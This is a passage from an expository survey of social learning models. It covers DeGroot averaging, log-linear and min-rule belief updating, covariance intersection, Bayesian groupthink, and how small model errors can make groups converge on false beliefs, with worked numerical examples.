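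This is a version of the law of large numbers. The variance of the final estimate is the sum of the agents' error variances, each multiplied by the square of that agent's influence. If no agent has more influence than s, this sum is at most s times the largest error variance, so it approaches zero as s does. But if one agent keeps a tenth of the influence no matter how large the society grows, a tenth of that agent's error stays in the final estimate.

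When listening is mutual and agents divide their attention equally among their neighbours, only an extremely popular agent can keep the society from being wise. The society is wise if the best-connected agent's share of all links shrinks to zero as the society grows. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* notes that a cap on the number of neighbours guarantees this.

Influence is harder to see when weights are unequal. Golub and Jackson consider a leader who divides a small part of their attention among many followers. If the leader gives the followers 10% in total, and each follower gives the leader 10% and keeps 90% for their own belief, the leader has half of all influence, whether there are ten followers or ten million. If each follower gave the leader only 1%, the leader's influence would fall to an eleventh.

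In another of their examples, agents stand in a queue, and each gives most of its attention to the agent in front and the rest to the agent behind. With a split of 90% to 10%, the agent at the front of a long queue has about 89% of the influence, even though only one other agent listens to it directly. Golub and Jackson prove that two conditions together rule out such cases. First, no small group may receive vastly more attention than it gives, which excludes the example with the leader. Second, small groups must pay some attention to the bulk of society, which excludes the queue because the agents at the front do not.

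A group of fixed size that keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention always prevents wisdom. Such a group resembles the royal family whose early mistakes can permanently mislead Bayesian voters. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* makes the same comparison and concludes that more equal networks help both naive and rational agents.

Golub and Jackson's theorem assumes that everyone starts with a signal. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies groups in which some agents start with none. A signal's final weight then depends on how much of the network lies closer to its holder than to any other informed agent. A network that would be wise if everyone had a signal may use only a fraction of the available information.

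### When evidence keeps arriving

A small group with one signal each cannot be sure of the truth under any rule. It can become sure if signals keep arriving, and Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, adapted DeGroot's rule to this case. Each agent first applies Bayes' rule to its own new signal and then averages the result with its neighbours' last beliefs:

new belief of i = a_ii × (i's Bayesian posterior) + Σ a_ij × (j's last belief),

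where the sum runs over i's neighbours and all the weights, including a_ii, add up to one. In the log-linear version, which Molavi and colleagues study, the agent averages first and then adds the full weight of its new signal:

log-odds_i(t+1) = log [P(s | A) / P(s | B)] + Σ a_ij × log-odds_j(t).

Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that, under the 2012 rule, all agents become certain of the truth with probability one if four conditions hold. Information must be able to travel from every agent to every other. Every agent must give some weight to its own posterior. At least one agent must initially assign positive probability to the true state. For each false state, at least one agent must receive signals that distinguish that state from the true one.

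In one example, seven agents stand in a ring and each hears only from the next. There are eight possible states, and each agent's signals can rule out just one false state, a different one for each agent. Alone, each agent would be left with seven candidates, but by averaging their beliefs they all find the true state.

The proof shows that every agent's forecasts of its own signals eventually become accurate, so the probability an agent gives to any false state it can tell from the truth must go to zero. Its belief always includes a share of its neighbours' beliefs, so theirs must also go to zero, and so must their neighbours' in turn. This holds even if the least informed agents have the most influence. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) notes that these conditions are less demanding than Golub and Jackson's and points to the ongoing arrival of information as the reason.

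The group can fail to find the truth if one agent listens to another who doesn't listen back. Suppose one agent receives signals that reveal the state with certainty, but places a weight of 20% on the belief of a neighbour who receives no useful signals and never listens to anyone. If the neighbour always gives each of the two states a probability of 50%, the informed agent gives the false state a probability of 10% forever, although it would have ruled that state out after its first signal if it had ignored the neighbour.

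A Bayesian who gives the true state a prior probability of zero can never learn it, because multiplying zero by any likelihood leaves zero. An agent that follows the 2012 rule can recover from this error because it averages probabilities. It gains some belief in the true state as soon as a neighbour has any, and its own signals can then strengthen that belief. If agents average log-odds instead, the error spreads. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so one agent that wrongly excludes the true state will make all its listeners exclude it too.

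### Deriving the rules from axioms

Rather than pick a rule, Molavi and colleagues began with general assumptions about agents and worked out which rules satisfy them. They always assume imperfect recall, which means that agents use only their neighbours' latest beliefs. They then add three conditions:

- Label neutrality: renaming the states makes no difference to how an agent combines beliefs.
- Monotonicity: if a neighbour's belief in a state rises at the expense of the others, so does the agent's.
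- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the agent's relative belief in A and B depends only on the relative beliefs in A and B around it, whatever anyone thinks of C.

If there are at least three states, only the log-linear rule satisfies all of these conditions. The theorem doesn't restrict the weights, except that they must be positive.

DeGroot's rule violates the last condition. Suppose an agent gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and its only neighbour gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. Taking the simple average, the agent gives A 35% and B 20%, so A is 1.75 times as likely as B. If both had learned that C was false before averaging, the ratio would have been 1.4. Because the neighbour puts most of its belief on C, it has little influence on the ratio of A to B unless C is ruled out first. With the log-linear rule and equal weights, the ratio is 1.41 in either case.

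DeGroot's rule satisfies a different kind of independence, which Molavi and colleagues call separability. An agent's new probability for A depends only on the probabilities that it and its neighbours gave to A, not on how they divided the rest between B and C. When Molavi and colleagues replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with separability and keep the other assumptions, they get a linear rule of DeGroot's type. With only two states, both kinds of independence hold trivially, so the axioms do not distinguish the two rules.

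The log-linear rule is also closer to Bayes' rule. Molavi and colleagues show that fully Bayesian agents satisfy the same three conditions on certain networks where simple subtraction is enough to avoid double counting. Bayesian updating is then log-linear as well, but it uses the whole history of reports, and older reports can have negative weights. On these networks, a log-linear agent with imperfect recall differs from a Bayesian mainly because it can't remember the earlier reports needed for that subtraction.

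### Which weights let agents learn?

The axioms don't guarantee that agents learn the truth. Molavi and colleagues prove that agents learn it under both the log-linear and the DeGroot-type rule with continuing signals if two further conditions hold.

One condition is that agents must not stop listening to their neighbours too soon, because some agents depend on others to tell two states apart. The weights on neighbours may shrink over time, but they must shrink more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of periods. Constant weights always satisfy this condition, as do weights that fall as 1/√t. Under the log-linear rule, weights that fall as 1/t² can leave some agents uncertain forever if the network has agents more than one link apart.

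The other condition is unanimity: an agent whose neighbours all share its belief keeps that belief. For both rules, this is equivalent to the weights adding up to one. A single log-linear agent with no neighbours shows why this matters. Suppose it multiplies its old log-odds by a number ρ each period and adds the weight of its new signal. If ρ is one, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian and every signal counts equally.

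If ρ is two, the agent doubles the weight of its old evidence each time a new signal arrives. Its first signal then outweighs all later signals combined, unless every one of them points the other way. If signals are right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that the first one is misleading. The agent then becomes certain of the false state, however much good evidence follows.

If ρ is one half, the agent halves the weight of its old evidence each time it receives a signal, so the total weight never exceeds twice that of one signal. However many signals it receives, its belief stays between 16% and 84%, and it is never more confident than a Bayesian who has seen two signals that agree.

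Molavi and colleagues extend this to a wider class of rules that includes DeGroot's. In these rules, an agent applies the same function to its neighbours' probabilities for each state, then rescales the results. The function is homogeneous of degree ρ if doubling all its input probabilities multiplies its output by 2^ρ. For the log-linear rule, ρ is the sum of the weights. If ρ is above one for every agent, they all become certain of a false state with positive probability. If ρ is below one for every agent, they all remain in doubt forever.

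Even a unanimous rule can fail if it departs too far from the log-linear one. Molavi and colleagues measure the departure by what they call logarithmic curvature. It is easiest to understand in a family of rules where the agent combines the probabilities for each state θ as

(Σ a_ij × p_j(θ)^ξ)^(1/ξ)

and then rescales. The curvature is the exponent ξ. DeGroot's rule has ξ = 1, the log-linear rule is the limit as ξ approaches 0, and ξ = −1 gives the harmonic mean. With unanimous rules and constant weights, all agents learn the truth if the curvature lies between −1 and 1. DeGroot's rule is therefore at the edge of the safe range.

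Learning can fail at the extremes outside this range. As ξ grows very large, agents adopt the highest probability they find for each state. Suppose two agents hear each other, only one of them receives useful signals, and both are already nearly certain of the truth. A good signal lowers the informed agent's belief in the false state but leaves the other agent's belief unchanged. Both then adopt the higher belief, so their doubt barely shrinks. A misleading signal, however, does increase their doubt, so they never settle on the truth.

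As ξ becomes very negative, agents take the lowest probability for each state instead. If both agents start by giving the true state a low probability, a misleading signal lowers it further, while a good signal to one agent barely raises it because both then take the other's lower number. The agents can therefore become certain that a false state is true.

Oukaci and colleagues prove that agents who use different rules, and who may change them over time, all still learn the true state. The proof rewrites the whole process as a log-linear rule with random weights. Their result is symmetric, like the curvature range, since each rule that leans towards the most confident opinions has a mirror image that leans towards the most doubtful, and agents can learn with either.

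### Repeating the first Bayesian step

In *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016) derive simple rules in another way. They assume that agents do the first round of Bayesian updating correctly, since that round is easy, and then apply the same formula in every later round, as if their neighbours' new opinions were also fresh and independent. They compare the first round to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as slow, deliberate thinking, and the later rounds to fast, automatic thinking.

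If the agents are estimating a number, have normally distributed signals and start with no prior opinion, this produces DeGroot's rule. Each neighbour's weight is proportional to the precision (inverse variance) of its signal. With some other types of signal, the weights add up to one only if signal quality is suitably balanced between neighbours. Otherwise the estimates may shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Rahimian and Jadbabaie conclude that DeGroot's rule rests on fragile assumptions.

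Agents who reach agreement don't necessarily make the best use of their evidence. If all signals are equally good, the agreed estimate is the best possible only if every agent listens to the same number of agents and has the same number of listeners. This is much stricter than Golub and Jackson's condition, which only requires errors to vanish as the group grows.

When agents exchange probabilities instead of estimates and all start from even chances, the first Bayesian step is to multiply the probabilities together and rescale. This is the log-linear rule with every weight equal to one. Agents do not need to weight their neighbours by quality, because a neighbour with a better signal already reports a more extreme belief. However, the weights add up to at least two for any agent with a neighbour, so the rule is not unanimous.

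In the example with Lena, Max and Nora, this rule gives Max the right answer, 97.7%, after one round. In the second round, he adds up everyone's log-odds again, although they now contain evidence he has already counted, so his log-odds double and his belief rises to 99.94%. A few rounds later, all three are practically certain of A.

The same thing happens when the evidence is weak. If each of them had a 70% signal, with Lena's and Max's pointing to A and Nora's to B, the correct probability of A would be 70%, but they would still become certain of A and be wrong in three such cases out of ten. Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that, in general, the agents become certain of whichever hypothesis best fits the signals when each signal is weighted by its holder's centrality, a measure of position in the network. Giving everyone equal centrality corrects the choice of hypothesis but not the overconfidence.

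Rahimian and Jadbabaie contrast this with Kahneman's advice to collect each person's judgment privately before any discussion. Someone who did so could multiply the initial beliefs together only once.

### Keeping the lowest belief

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, give up averaging altogether. In their min-rule, each agent keeps two beliefs. Its private belief comes from applying Bayes' rule to its own signals and nothing else. The belief it reports to others comes from a comparison. For each hypothesis θ, the agent takes

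min {its private belief in θ, its own last reported belief in θ, its neighbours' last reported beliefs in θ}

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose there are three hypotheses, A, B and C. A neighbour reports 49% for A, 49% for B and 2% for C. Max's private belief and last reported belief are both 49% for A, 2% for B and 49% for C. Under the min-rule, Max takes the lowest value for each hypothesis (49%, 2% and 2%) and rescales them to sum to 100%, so he reports about 92% for A. With equal weights, the log-linear rule would give 71% and DeGroot averaging 49%. The min-rule works well here because the two agents have evidence against different hypotheses. If they started with even priors and saw separate signals, its result is also the exact Bayesian answer.

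When agents have evidence against the same hypothesis, the min-rule keeps only the strongest evidence. If an agent receives two reports that each give a hypothesis a 70% probability, the min-rule leaves the agent's belief at 70%, as averaging would. The agent therefore never double-counts a copied report, but it also gains nothing from an independent one.

The private belief prevents agents from convincing themselves of a falsehood, which can otherwise happen at the extreme where they take the lowest belief. An agent whose signals can rule out a false hypothesis will eventually do so, because its neighbours cannot affect its private belief. Its reported belief in that hypothesis then falls towards zero, and its listeners pass the low number on. As the false hypotheses lose probability, rescaling raises the probability of the true one.

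Mitra and colleagues prove that every agent learns the truth this way, and in the long run faster than with the averaging rules. In a fixed network, it is enough that, for each pair of hypotheses, any agent that cannot tell them apart can receive information, directly or indirectly, from one that can. Not every agent has to be able to reach every other. The links may also change over time, as long as those that appear within each period of some fixed length together connect everyone.

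Under the min-rule, a single unjustified low report can suppress a true hypothesis, so Mitra and colleagues also offer a version that discards extreme reports as a defence against liars. Even when everyone is honest, the rule relies on one hypothesis fitting every agent's signals. If each hypothesis conflicts with some agent's evidence, low beliefs spread for all of them, and the agents cannot reliably find the one that fits the group's evidence best. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that an existing log-linear method can still find it.

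## How much precision do simpler rules give up when the model is right?

Suppose two sensors estimate the same number, and each estimate has a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, a Bayesian with no prior opinion averages the two estimates, and the average has a variance of 0.5. If the sensors share all their errors, the average still has a variance of 1. An agent that assumes independence will report a variance of 0.5 in both cases, so it will be overconfident in the second. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns of this kind of overconfidence in robotics.

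The engineers Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced a safer method, covariance intersection, in 1997. The agent gives the two estimates weights ω and 1 − ω and calculates the variance V of the combined estimate from

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the original variances. It usually picks the ω that makes V smallest. In the example above, which comes from Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, V is 1 for any choice of ω. The true variance is never larger than V, however the errors are related. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) gives the condition for this guarantee, which is that neither of the original variances is itself too small.

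If the two errors are independent, the agent in this example is as accurate as a Bayesian, because both average the two estimates, but it reports twice the true variance. With unequal variances, it can also be less accurate. For example, if the variances are 1 and 4, a Bayesian who knows that the errors are independent weights the estimates 4 to 1 and gets a variance of 0.8. Covariance intersection puts all the weight on the better estimate, so the variance stays at 1.

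Covariance intersection is more useful when agents estimate several quantities at once. Suppose one robot estimates its position with a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another robot estimates the same position with these variances reversed. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction, or 3.2 in total, compared with 5 for either robot alone. If the two robots' errors are independent, the correct total is 1.6.

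*State Estimation* (2026) describes the method as pessimistic because it treats all data as fully correlated and can't take advantage of independent information. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that this pessimism is unavoidable for two estimates, because any linear method that reports a smaller variance must understate the true one for some possible correlation. Their proof doesn't extend to three or more estimates, where their example suggests a tighter bound may exist.

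Covariance intersection is the log-linear rule applied to normal distributions, as Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) show in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*. The logarithm of a normal density with mean m and variance V is −(x − m)²/2V plus a constant. Averaging two such logarithms also averages 1/V, which gives the formula above. Given ten independent estimates, each with a variance of 1, a Bayesian with a flat prior adds the logarithms and reports a variance of 0.1, while log-linear agents whose weights add up to one still report 1.

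The formula for V doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. If two agents report 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, covariance intersection with equal weights gives 5 with a variance of 1, although both agents consider 5 very unlikely. Averaging the two densities instead, as in DeGroot's rule, gives a variance of 26. According to *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021), if any estimate is overconfident, the log-linear result very probably will be too.

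### The cost of unequal influence

DeGroot averaging can make the final estimate less precise, even when all errors are independent. If every agent starts with an estimate of variance 1, the final variance is the sum of their squared influences. For n agents, the lowest possible variance is 1/n, which they reach when they all have equal influence.

In the line of Lena, Max and Nora, equal weights give influences of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The variance is then 17/49, or about 0.347, which is only 4% above the best possible value of 1/3.

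The loss is much greater in a star, where one agent in the middle (the hub) exchanges beliefs with 100 others (the leaves), who have no other neighbours. The hub averages 101 beliefs and each leaf averages two, so the hub has 101/301 of all influence, about a third, and each leaf has 2/301. The variance is 0.117, about 12 times the best possible value of 1/101. The 101 agents do about as well as eight or nine agents with equal influence. Adding leaves barely helps, because the hub always has more than a third of the influence and the variance never falls below 1/9.

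Agents can avoid this loss without knowing the whole network. In *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015) use weights that give every agent equal influence when listening is mutual. Each agent tells its neighbours how many beliefs it averages. Two neighbours then give each other's beliefs a weight of one divided by twice the larger of their two numbers. Each agent gives the remaining weight to its own belief.

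In the star, each leaf then gives the hub a weight of only 1/202. The group eventually reaches the best possible estimate, but differences between leaves take about 140 rounds to halve, compared with one round if each leaf weights its own belief and the hub's equally. A group that has to act after ten rounds might reasonably prefer equal weights, even though that rule is less accurate in the long run. For fixed networks, Nedić and colleagues also give a version in which agents remember one earlier round, with a guaranteed speed that is better by a factor of n.

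### How fast do groups reject a false hypothesis?

When signals keep arriving, all these rules can lead agents to the truth, so we compare them by how quickly they do. A lone Bayesian's belief in a false hypothesis eventually shrinks roughly as e^(−Kt), where t is the number of signals and K is the KL divergence between the signals' true distribution and the one the false hypothesis predicts. If a Bayesian could see every agent's signals, and the signals were independent, the rate would be the sum of all the agents' divergences.

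In *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014) prove that a group using the log-linear rule learns at a rate equal to the average of the agents' divergences, weighted by influence. Each signal enters its holder's log-odds at full weight, but as the agents average, its weight in everyone's log-odds approaches the holder's influence. Since the influences sum to one, a round of n signals moves the group about as far as one typical signal would move a lone Bayesian.

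For the min-rule, Mitra and colleagues prove that the rate is at least the largest divergence of any agent. The table compares the three for ten agents with equal influence, where each informed agent has a divergence of 0.5 and each uninformed agent has zero.

| Rate of rejecting the false hypothesis | One agent informed | All ten informed |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with all the signals | 0.5 | 5 |
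| Log-linear rule | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Min-rule | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |

Odds of a thousand to one against the false hypothesis correspond to log-odds of 6.9. An agent reaches them in about 14 rounds at a rate of 0.5 per round, about 138 rounds at 0.05, and two rounds at 5. When only one of ten agents is informed, the min-rule loses nothing in the long run, while the log-linear rule weakens the useful evidence by averaging it with the beliefs of nine uninformed agents. When all ten are equally informed, the min-rule guarantees a rate no better than the log-linear rule's, and both are a tenth of the rate the evidence supports.

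However, the log-linear agents still have all the evidence. In both columns, their log-odds are about a tenth of the Bayesian's, so if they know that there are ten of them and that their signals are independent, they can multiply by ten and get nearly the right answer. They don't have to multiply to choose the more likely of two hypotheses, because dividing log-odds by ten doesn't change their sign. An agent's newest signals count too much until the others have averaged them, but this distortion doesn't build up or affect the long-run rate. Multiplying doesn't help min-rule agents in the same way, because they have discarded all but the strongest evidence.

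If all ten agents had seen the same signals, the correct rate would be 0.5, which the log-linear rule already gives, and multiplying it by ten would be a serious mistake. Lalitha and colleagues allow signals to be correlated between agents, and their formula for the rate uses only each agent's own divergence. The factor of ten in the second column is therefore a precaution like the factor of two in covariance intersection. How much precision it gives up depends on how much of the evidence is independent.

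When agents have unequal influence, the log-linear rate depends on which of them has the evidence. Suppose only one agent in the star of 101 is informed, again with a divergence of 0.5. The group reaches odds of a thousand to one in about 40 rounds if that agent is the hub, but needs about 2,000 if it is a leaf. The min-rule's guaranteed rate is 0.5 in either case, and Mitra and colleagues consider this independence from the network a main advantage.

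Averaging probabilities, as in the 2012 rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues, is slower still. Lalitha and colleagues show that averaging log-odds guarantees a learning rate higher than an upper bound on that rule's rate. They also found the difference in a simulation of two agents who each had evidence the other lacked.

### Bayesians who see only actions

Even a group of Bayesians can fall far short of a single Bayesian who sees all the signals. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies fully Bayesian agents who each receive a new private signal every period, choose the action that looks best for that period, and then see what everyone else chose. If n agents shared their signals, their probability of a mistake would fall n times as fast as a lone agent's. When they see only one another's actions, no group can exceed a fixed speed, however large it is. With normally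 distributed signals, that limit is four times the speed of a lone agent, so a thousand Bayesians who watch one another's choices eventually do no better than four who share their signals.

The cause is a wrong consensus that forms by chance and then lasts. Once everyone has chosen the same action, an agent needs strong private evidence to choose differently. When nobody switches, each agent infers that nobody else has such evidence, which slightly strengthens the consensus. A larger group has more agents who could dissent, but each is less willing to do so. Harel and colleagues prove that if such a consensus lasts long enough, every agent's private signals will almost certainly point strongly to the correct action, even though every agent still chooses the wrong one.

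Harel and colleagues consider larger and larger groups in which each agent's signal becomes weaker, so that the group's total evidence per period stays the same. In their example, pooling one period's signals would allow a correct choice 84% of the time, and pooling four periods' signals about 98%. But when agents in a very large group see only each other's actions, everyone almost certainly follows the first period's majority from the second period on, for any fixed number of periods. That majority is right only about 79% of the time.

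Harel and colleagues contrast this with the averaging models, where groups use their information efficiently, and attribute the difference to the assumptions about rationality. What the agents can observe seems at least as important. In the averaging models, agents hear one another's beliefs, which reveal much more than actions do. If Bayesians announced their beliefs to the whole group each period, they could work out the weight of each new signal by subtraction and would learn at full speed. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) reports a recent result that a similar limit holds for the slowest learner in a group even if a planner dictates how everyone acts, so replacing Bayes' rule with another rule could not remove that limit.

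Simple agents who share beliefs can outperform Bayesians who see only actions. With normal signals, log-linear agents in a star network of 101 agents reduce their mistakes between eight and nine times as fast as a lone agent in the long run, even though the hub has far too much influence. Bayesians who see everyone's actions cannot exceed four times the lone agent's rate.

Brandl and colleagues study a different setting, in which each agent acts once, after seeing its predecessors' choices. They call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. This is stricter than requiring that agents eventually choose correctly. If agent t errs with probability 1/t, for example, the chance of error approaches zero, but the expected number of wrong choices, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. If all signals were public, learning would always be efficient.

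When agents see only actions, efficiency depends on how often someone receives a signal strong enough to contradict the crowd. In the model, the probability that a signal alone would push an agent's belief in a state below a small number q is roughly proportional to q^α, so very strong signals are rarer when α is larger. Learning is efficient if α is below one and inefficient otherwise, including when private beliefs are spread evenly between zero and one (α = 1).

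Hiding some of the history can help a little. Suppose nearly all signals are right two thirds of the time, and a very few reveal the truth. If all agents see all earlier choices, they follow the first agent until someone receives a revealing signal, so they start out wrong about a third of the time. If the second agent cannot see the first one's choice, later agents have two independent choices to learn from, and the chance that they start out wrong falls to 7/27, or about 26%.

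Brandl and colleagues prove that when α is at least one, no policy of revealing or hiding past choices can make learning efficient. The more agents know about the past, the less they rely on their own signals, and the less later agents can learn from their choices. Subsidies for choosing against the crowd can restore efficiency, but the planner must be prepared to offer substantial ones indefinitely. The expected payment can still be as small as the planner likes, because agents rarely accept them.

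Arieli and colleagues showed in 2025 that a mild mistake can lead agents to follow their own signals more often, as subsidies or a planner's instructions would. In their model, which Brandl and colleagues describe, agents update by Bayes' rule but think that others receive strong signals somewhat less often than they really do. A higher α means that strong signals are rarer. When α = 1, a correctly informed agent who has seen t identical choices breaks with them only if its private belief in the crowd's answer is below a threshold that shrinks as 1/t. If agents believe that α is 1.5 for everyone else, the threshold shrinks only as 1/t^(2/3). After a thousand identical choices, it has shrunk by a factor of about 100 instead of 1,000. These agents therefore break wrong consensuses sooner, and their expected number of mistakes is finite, while it is infinite for Bayesians with the correct model.

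## What happens to Bayesian groups when their model is slightly wrong?

A small error in the model usually does little harm to a Bayesian who learns alone. By Berk's theorem, the agent settles on the hypothesis that best fits the data, which is close to the truth if the model is nearly right. This is not always true of groups. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies Bayesian agents who learn mostly by watching one another's choices. If these agents are even slightly wrong about how tastes vary in the population, they can all become certain of one particular state, whatever the true state is.

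The state in their model is a number, such as the quality of a new product. Each agent in a very large population receives one private signal about it at the start. In every later period, each agent decides whether to recommend the product, then meets someone at random and sees what that person decided. Agents do not find out whether their recommendations were right, as when a product's effects on health take decades to appear. Because tastes differ, a recommendation may mean that the product is good or only that the person is easy to please. If everyone knows the true distribution of tastes, they can allow for this and all learn the true quality.

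### A small error that grows

Suppose each person's taste is a number between 0 and 1, and higher numbers mean that the person is easier to please. Once people agree on the product's quality, everyone with a taste above some cutoff c recommends it. A better product has a lower cutoff. Let F(c) be the share of people with tastes below c, who do not recommend it. Tastes are in fact spread evenly, so F(c) = c, but everyone believes that the share is

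F̂(c) = c + 0.1c(1 − c)(c − 0.3).

People therefore think that tastes are slightly less varied than they are. The two shares never differ by more than 0.85 percentage points.

Suppose the right cutoff is 0.7, and people's private signals have led them to it. Then 70% of them decline to recommend the product. They expected 70.8%, so they conclude that the product is slightly better than they thought. The cutoff that would explain 70% is 0.692. A lone observer watching another population whose cutoff was fixed at 0.7 would make the same mistake and stay at 0.692, less than 0.01 from the true value.

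Group members also act on their new belief. With a cutoff of 0.692, only 69.2% decline. This is again slightly fewer than they expected, so they lower the cutoff to 0.683. They treat the effect of their own optimism as further evidence of quality. The table shows this process from two different true states.

| Rounds of inference | Cutoff if the truth is 0.70 | Cutoff if the truth is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
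| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The cutoff drifts to 0.3 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. At 0.3 the perceived share equals the true share, so people see what they expect and nothing they observe reveals their mistake. If we replace 0.3 in the formula with another number, the cutoff drifts to that number instead, and we can make the error as small as we like by replacing 0.1 with a smaller number. In their first theorem, Frick and colleagues prove that for any state, some arbitrarily small misperception makes almost everyone certain of that state, regardless of the truth.

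The calculation is a heuristic version of the proof by Frick and colleagues. It assumes that people see the exact share of recommendations in every round and jump from being certain of one state to being certain of another, which a Bayesian would never do. In the full model, each agent sees one choice per period and never rules out any state. Frick and colleagues prove that in late periods nearly everyone's beliefs are close to those of the simplified process and have the same possible end points.

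### Why the truth drops out

A long-run belief ω̂ that lies inside the range of possible states has to satisfy

F̂(c(ω̂)) = F(c(ω̂)),

where c(ω̂) is the cutoff people use when they are certain of ω̂. The left side is the share they expect to decline, and the right side is the share that really does. The true state does not appear anywhere in this condition. Frick and colleagues describe such learning as "decoupled" from the state. Private signals do depend on the true state, but each agent has only one, and its weight shrinks relative to a growing record of other people's choices. Those choices depend on the true state only through what other people believe about it.

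If agents have the right model, F̂ and F are the same and every state satisfies the condition. The initial private signals then determine where beliefs settle, and they settle on the truth. If the model is slightly wrong, only the points where F̂ and F cross satisfy the condition, so the private signals can at most influence which of these points the group reaches.

The second theorem covers errors in general. If the curves are smooth enough to cross only a limited number of times, the range of true states divides into a few intervals, and everyone ends up certain of the same state whichever state in an interval is true. Beliefs may still rise with quality, but only in a few large steps.

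The direction of the error determines where these steps are. People who underestimate how varied tastes are usually end up with a middling belief, as in the example. In the simplified process, people who overestimate the variety end up at one of the two extremes. Frick and colleagues also consider a seller who pays for fake recommendations. If customers know how common the fakes are, they have no effect in the long run. If customers slightly underestimate how common they are, they keep seeing more recommendations than they expected and raising their opinion of the product, until they are certain it has the highest possible quality.

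Some small errors do less damage. If agents misjudge only how reliable private signals are, their beliefs start out slightly wrong but do not drift. Errors about other agents are more dangerous. Even if these errors average out across the population, the average belief can end up far from the truth.

Decoupling can also happen to a lone learner. Frick and colleagues give the example of someone who buys information only until they are confident, so their later observations no longer depend on the state. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* adds a case in which several explanations fit the data equally well. A worker with a poor record might lack ability, or might have ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel out. An arbitrarily small error in the worker's model can change which explanation they come to believe.

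### How long would the drift take?

The theorems describe where beliefs end up, but beliefs take an extremely long time to get there when the error is very small. In the full model, agents judge by the average of all the choices they have seen, which changes slowly once the record is long. Under the approximation that Frick and colleagues use for late periods, each round in the table corresponds to multiplying the elapsed time by about 2.7. For the cutoff to drift from 0.7 to 0.6, the elapsed time would have to grow by a factor of several hundred thousand. With an error ten times as large, so that the perceived share is off by up to 8.5 points, it would have to grow by a factor of only about four.

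Frick and colleagues say they care less about the formal discontinuity than about the practical lesson that slight misperceptions can do great harm. The calculation suggests that this lesson applies more to moderate errors, or to groups that interact for a very long time, than to tiny errors. Frick and colleagues also note that beliefs at any fixed date vary continuously with the error. A group with a slightly wrong model may therefore do better if it stops interacting at some point. Stopping never helps in social learning models where everyone's model is right.

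### What protects a group?

When the list of possible states is finite, everyone still learns the truth if the model's error is below some threshold. According to the third theorem, this threshold shrinks to zero as the list grows to fill the whole range.

The same example shows why. Suppose the possible cutoffs are 0.02 apart and the true cutoff is 0.7. People see that 70% decline. The true cutoff predicts 70.8% and the nearest alternative, 0.68, predicts 68.8%, so the true cutoff fits best and people keep believing it. If the possible cutoffs are only 0.01 apart, the nearest alternative is 0.69. It predicts 69.8%, which fits better than the true cutoff's prediction, so people switch to it. Their belief then continues down to 0.5, where the error is too small to justify another step.

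Frick and colleagues conclude that when people misjudge one another, agencies such as central banks and consumer protection bodies may leave them better informed in the end by making vague announcements rather than detailed ones. A detailed announcement gives people more to learn, but it also gives their beliefs more states to drift between.

A few experts can help too, but they must understand the others' mistake very well. Agents who know the true distribution of tastes, what everyone else believes about it, and exactly how many people are mistaken will learn the truth. Their choices then continue to depend on the true state, so the mistaken agents also come close to the truth if their error is small. This works even if the experts are a tiny minority, although the others' error must then be smaller. But if the experts are slightly wrong about how many people are mistaken, they too see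 an unexpected mix of choices. They adjust their beliefs to explain it, and the whole population can again become certain of an arbitrary state.

New evidence protects more reliably against model error. If every agent receives a new, sufficiently informative private signal in every period, long-run beliefs depend on the true state and change only gradually as the error grows. When the signals are weak compared with what agents learn from one another, a small error can still bring everyone close to the same wrong belief.

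### A model in which small errors are harmless

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They prove that agents who learn from others' choices become certain of the true state with probability one if their models are nearly correct. In the paper's setting, there are two possible states, and agents act once each, in sequence, after receiving a private signal and seeing all earlier choices. A steady share of the agents ignore the earlier choices and act on their private signals alone, and the others know that such agents exist.

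The independent agents make this possible because the mix of their choices always depends on the true state. When the other agents are almost certain of the truth, the true state fits the observed choices strictly better than the false one, as measured by KL divergence. A small error in the model changes both fits slightly but cannot make the false state fit better.

A larger error can stop agents from learning the truth. In one of Bohren and Hauser's examples, everyone slants evidence towards state R. An agent whose signal warrants a probability s for R reads it as s^ν, where ν is less than one. Suppose the true state is L, one agent in ten acts on private signals alone, and the probabilities that signals warrant are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper's formulas imply that agents still learn the truth if they read balanced evidence as giving R a probability of up to about 65%. Between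 65% and 70%, their beliefs never settle. Above 70%, they become certain of R.

Unbiased agents, who interpret signals correctly, can still be misled if they do not realise that others are partisan, because they end up believing the same thing as the partisans. This can also help the partisans. If 80% of the agents are unbiased, for example, everyone learns the truth, however strong the partisans' bias.

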